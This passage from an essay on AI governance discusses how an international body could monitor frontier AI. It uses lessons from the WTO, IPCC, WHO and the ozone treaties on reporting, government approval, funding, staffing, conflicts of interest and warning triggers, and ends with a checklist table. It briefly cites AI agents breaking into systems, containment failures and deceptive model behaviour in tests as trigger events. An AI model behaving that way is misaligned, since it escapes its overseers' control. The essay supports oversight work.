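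The WTO's staff found a partial remedy. Since the 2008 financial crisis they have compiled trade measures from official and press sources and asked each government to verify its entry. A government that ignores the request still appears in the report. An AI body could do the same for data centres and chip imports, because it could draft nearly every member's entry from public data. This doesn't work for training runs or internal deployment, because outsiders can't draft those entries. For those, the body needs either a law in the developer's home country or a benefit that members lose by not filing, such as easier access to advanced chips.

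### Slow approval and fast updates

An accurate report has no effect if governments feel free to ignore it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) deals with this by having delegates from its 195 member states approve the summary for policymakers line by line, after scientists have written a long assessment. According to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), the whole process typically takes five to seven years. But a government that has accepted every sentence finds it awkward to dispute the findings at the next negotiation.

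Government approval takes time and can also weaken the summary. In 2014 Robert Stavins, an economist who led a chapter on international cooperation, complained that delegates had removed about three quarters of that section from the summary because they could not agree on it. The full chapter survived, but ministers read the summary instead. Critics have also accused the panel of softening its predictions about climate impacts to reach agreement. Approval does not bind later governments either, and in January 2026 Trump ordered the United States out of the panel.

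Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, had full editorial control. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment on drafts and record a dissent, but they could not block any of the text. The Irish representative used this right to object that the interim version, published in May 2024, was too negative in tone. The first full report followed in January 2025. Because a year was too long to wait between reports, the team published two short updates in October and November 2025, before the second full report in February 2026.

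Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, which gives a rough idea of how quickly a report would become outdated. Over a six-year cycle, the compute used to train the largest models would grow about 15,600-fold (5^6), and a report that relied on research from the start of the cycle would describe systems that nobody used any more. A one-year cycle would still allow fivefold growth. Even the February 2026 edition came out before the Hugging Face breach, probably the most important incident of the year.

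Speed leaves less time for other researchers to repeat a result, and peer review takes longer than the gap between updates. In 2010 the climate panel had to admit that its 2007 report was wrong to warn that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, a claim that came from a campaign group's report that no journal had reviewed. Pouget and colleagues note that the AI report cannot rely on peer-reviewed work alone, because much of the important research appears elsewhere first. The AI report also had no way to take in confidential company data, and because no government approved it, no government has to defend it.

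Pouget and colleagues conclude that a single process cannot be fast, rigorous and politically accepted all at once. They recommend a slow UN report that governments help to write, covering benefits as well as risks, and a separate annual report by independent scientists on the most advanced systems. They warned the UN that a purely scientific process might dilute the content on AI risks and still lack the political acceptance that comes from involving governments. The UN Panel, with its 40 independent experts, is fairly close to what they advised against. They also describe a model between the two, the UN-linked platform on biodiversity, where governments set the scope at the start and approve the summary, but with less detailed scrutiny.

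A monitoring body might work better if governments approved its method line by line, including the definitions, the thresholds and the list of evidence that counts, and revised it every two or three years, but had no say over individual findings. A government that had agreed that 10 gigawatt-hours of unexplained electricity use warranted a notice would find it hard to call its own notice biased. This would not work for questions that need judgement, such as whether a model's behaviour in a test was deceptive.

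Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN Panel, is an obvious choice for any of these roles, but a new body would do well to choose someone else. A government that distrusts him now has a reason to dismiss the supposedly separate reports together.

### Money, pay and old employers

The UK AI Security Institute, the best-resourced national tester, spends about £66 million a year. Its American counterpart started with up to $10 million from Congress. An international body would need less money than the British institute if it left large-scale testing to the national institutes. About six examiners could cover the leading developers at the pace of METR's review of Anthropic. Staffing one seat at a duty desk around the clock takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and each person works about 40, less holidays. With image analysts, statisticians, lawyers and managers included, 50 people would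 be a reasonable start.

Paying 50 people £145,000 each, roughly the top of the range the UK institute has advertised for technical staff, would cost £7.25 million a year. Doubling that to cover offices, travel and equipment gives about £15 million, less than a quarter of the UK institute's budget. Governments could easily find this money, but hiring good examiners would be harder, because leading American developers have advertised research jobs at several times that salary, not counting shares.

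Some people do take the pay cut. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. Testers there can examine many companies' models, which no developer's own staff can do. A body without that access would lose both its evidence and this way of attracting staff. The IAEA has generally limited professional staff to about seven years, which keeps people moving between the agency and their home institutions but also means it loses experts. In AI, three-year secondments from national institutes might be more realistic than careers at the international body.

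The budget needs protection from the members as well. The WHO has relied heavily on voluntary contributions, often tied to particular projects, and the United States was its largest donor. After the United States announced in January 2025 that it would leave, the WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. The UN's regular budget is safer in principle because members must pay fixed shares, with no state paying more than 22%. Free use of AI models is also a contribution, and although a small nonprofit such as METR can defend accepting it, an international body should pay for the models it uses.

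Blocked appointments can stop even a well-funded body from working. WTO members choose judges for its appeals court by consensus. The United States blocked new appointments for years, and when the terms of two of the last three judges ended in December 2019, the court could no longer hear cases. If a monitoring body's director or chief scientist needs every member's consent, a member that dislikes a finding can wait for the term to end and block a replacement. Appointing by majority vote and keeping the outgoing person in office until a successor arrives would prevent this.

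Governments usually nominate experts, as they do for the IPCC, whose scientific bureau then selects from the nominees. This helps poorer countries get their experts considered, but officials tend to nominate people who won't embarrass them. The UN let experts apply directly for its AI Panel and limited it to two members from any one country or affiliation. The affiliation limit is especially useful in AI, because one company could easily supply a dozen of the best-qualified candidates.

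The WHO's handling of the 2009 swine flu pandemic shows how hidden ties can damage trust in a defensible decision. The WHO kept the names of its emergency committee members secret during the pandemic. In 2010 a BMJ investigation reported that scientists who had helped write the WHO's earlier guidance on pandemic drugs had taken money from the manufacturers, and that the WHO had not published this. There was no proof that the money had changed the advice, but the argument had shifted to the undisclosed ties.

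If an AI body banned everyone with industry ties, few of its members would ever have trained a large model. The WHO's cancer agency has a better rule for its reviews of suspected carcinogens. A scientist who has essential knowledge but also a conflict of interest may attend as an "invited specialist", answer questions and join the discussion. Invited specialists may not chair, write up the cancer evidence or help decide the conclusion.

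The declaration form should also ask AI examiners about shares they cannot easily sell and contracts that limit what they can say. Former employees of private AI companies may hold such shares, and with Anthropic and OpenAI both preparing to go public, these could be worth more than a lifetime of public pay. The only workable rule is to keep former employees who hold them out of findings about their old company and its close rivals. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI later released former staff from these agreements, but an examiner bound by a similar promise to another developer could not write an honest report about that developer.

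Organisations can also have conflicts of interest. The EU's AI Office has hired outside researchers, including METR specialists, to help with oversight, according to 24 Chasa's *Страхове от AI разтърсиха Силициевата долина, Европа обаче остава спокойна*, a Bulgarian account of a Politico story. Few people know the subject better, but METR needs the companies the Office oversees to keep giving it access, and has admitted that this affected how it worded part of one report. The Office can reduce the problem by consulting METR on methods and having others judge individual companies.

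### From a warning to a decision

Even if the body is independent and right, somebody still has to read its warnings. Heads of government have shown limited interest so far. According to mitk.am, EU leaders first scheduled a discussion of AI at a summit in Dublin in November 2026, four years after ChatGPT appeared, and the Latvian prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, said on his way in that there were much more important issues. He meant the question of who should represent the EU in peace talks over Ukraine. That was a fair point, but on most days a prime minister will see something else as more important than AI. Warnings should therefore go to a named official with a deputy, who must acknowledge them within a day and has the right to put them on a minister's agenda.

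Deciding whether to hold a meeting takes time too, and states will argue about it at the worst possible moment unless a rule settles it beforehand. Triggers that outsiders can observe are safer than the capability thresholds in the Norwegian-Finnish call:

- an AI agent has broken into systems in a second country
- a member has left a request for clarification unanswered for 14 days
- two developers have reported the same kind of containment failure within a month

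WTO members adopt a dispute ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. A monitoring body could apply the same rule to meetings, so that a trigger leads to a meeting unless all members agree to cancel it. No single government could then prevent a discussion, although it could still refuse to act afterwards.

Members will sometimes dispute a finding, and sometimes they will be right. A member should have a short fixed period to reply, perhaps ten working days, after which the body publishes the finding and the reply together. If the member offers new evidence, a team that did not work on the finding should examine it. Ten days is too long for urgent warnings, so the body should send those at once, marked as disputed. The International AI Safety Report sets a good precedent by printing dissents, but a dissent about tone is easier to print than a denial that a data centre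 exists.

The WHO declared the new coronavirus an international emergency, its highest level of alarm at the time, on 30 January 2020. The alarm was on time and came with specific advice to every country, including active surveillance, isolation of cases and contact tracing. But the advice was not binding, and an independent panel later called February 2020 a "lost month" because so many governments waited to see what would happen. The members of an AI body could agree in advance on a binding default step for each level of warning, for instance that national institutes test their own developers' models within a week for the fault that prompted the warning.

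Critics of monitoring go further and argue that if no one has to act on its findings, the body is an expensive way to document a disaster without preventing it. They add that it may do harm by letting governments claim they are dealing with the problem. The climate record supports them. Governments have had the IPCC's reports since 1990, and annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since then.

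Pouget and colleagues give the usual reply, that shared scientific understanding came before progress on climate, biodiversity and radiation, though it does not guarantee cooperation. The ozone layer is the strongest example. In 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and observation but required no cuts in ozone-depleting gases. Two years later they agreed on cuts in the Montreal Protocol, which also provided for regular scientific assessments and let a large majority tighten the cuts without a new treaty. Ozone was an easier problem, however, because a handful of chemical companies made the gases and could develop substitutes. Frontier AI has just as few developers, but there is no substitute that they would accept.

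The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models seems to be better evidence than any environmental treaty that a monitoring body can be useful without powers of its own. The US government acted on a tip. Anthropic disputed how serious the reported weakness was, and no trusted outside body could tell officials who was right. The EU can also order a company to withdraw a model. Because several governments can already act on a finding, a body without that power can still be useful if it sends them its findings and they have promised to answer in writing.

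The bill to ban superintelligence would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Slow hiring normally hurts the regulator, but under this bill it would hurt the developers, giving them an interest in a well-staffed department. A hostile administration could also prolong the pause by not hiring anyone, and the bill has little prospect of becoming law under this president. A milder version, which might appeal to more governments, would suspend the review deadline for a country's developers if the body could not finish reviewing a declaration in time because that country had not paid its contribution.

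An outsider can check most of these conditions without seeing a single confidential document.

| Condition | Visible sign that it is not met |
|---|---|
| Members count the same things | A joint total jumps in the year that a member changes its law, and no figure on the old definition appears beside it |
| Members report | The body publishes totals without a list of who filed |
| Reports are current | The newest model in the latest report has already left the market |
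| Governments don't edit the findings | The summary is vaguer than the chapter it summarises |
| No member can block appointments | A senior post has been empty for six months |
| No single payer can close the body | One member provides more than about a fifth of the budget, or a company provides services free |
| Experts have no stake in the result | There is no public register of shares, job offers and non-disparagement agreements |
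| Staff can do their own checks | Every test result in the report comes from the developer |
| Warnings reach someone | The body cannot give the name of tonight's duty officer in each capital |
| Findings lead to decisions | A trigger has passed with neither a meeting nor a written reason for not holding one |
| Disputes come to an end | A finding has been "under review" for more than three months |
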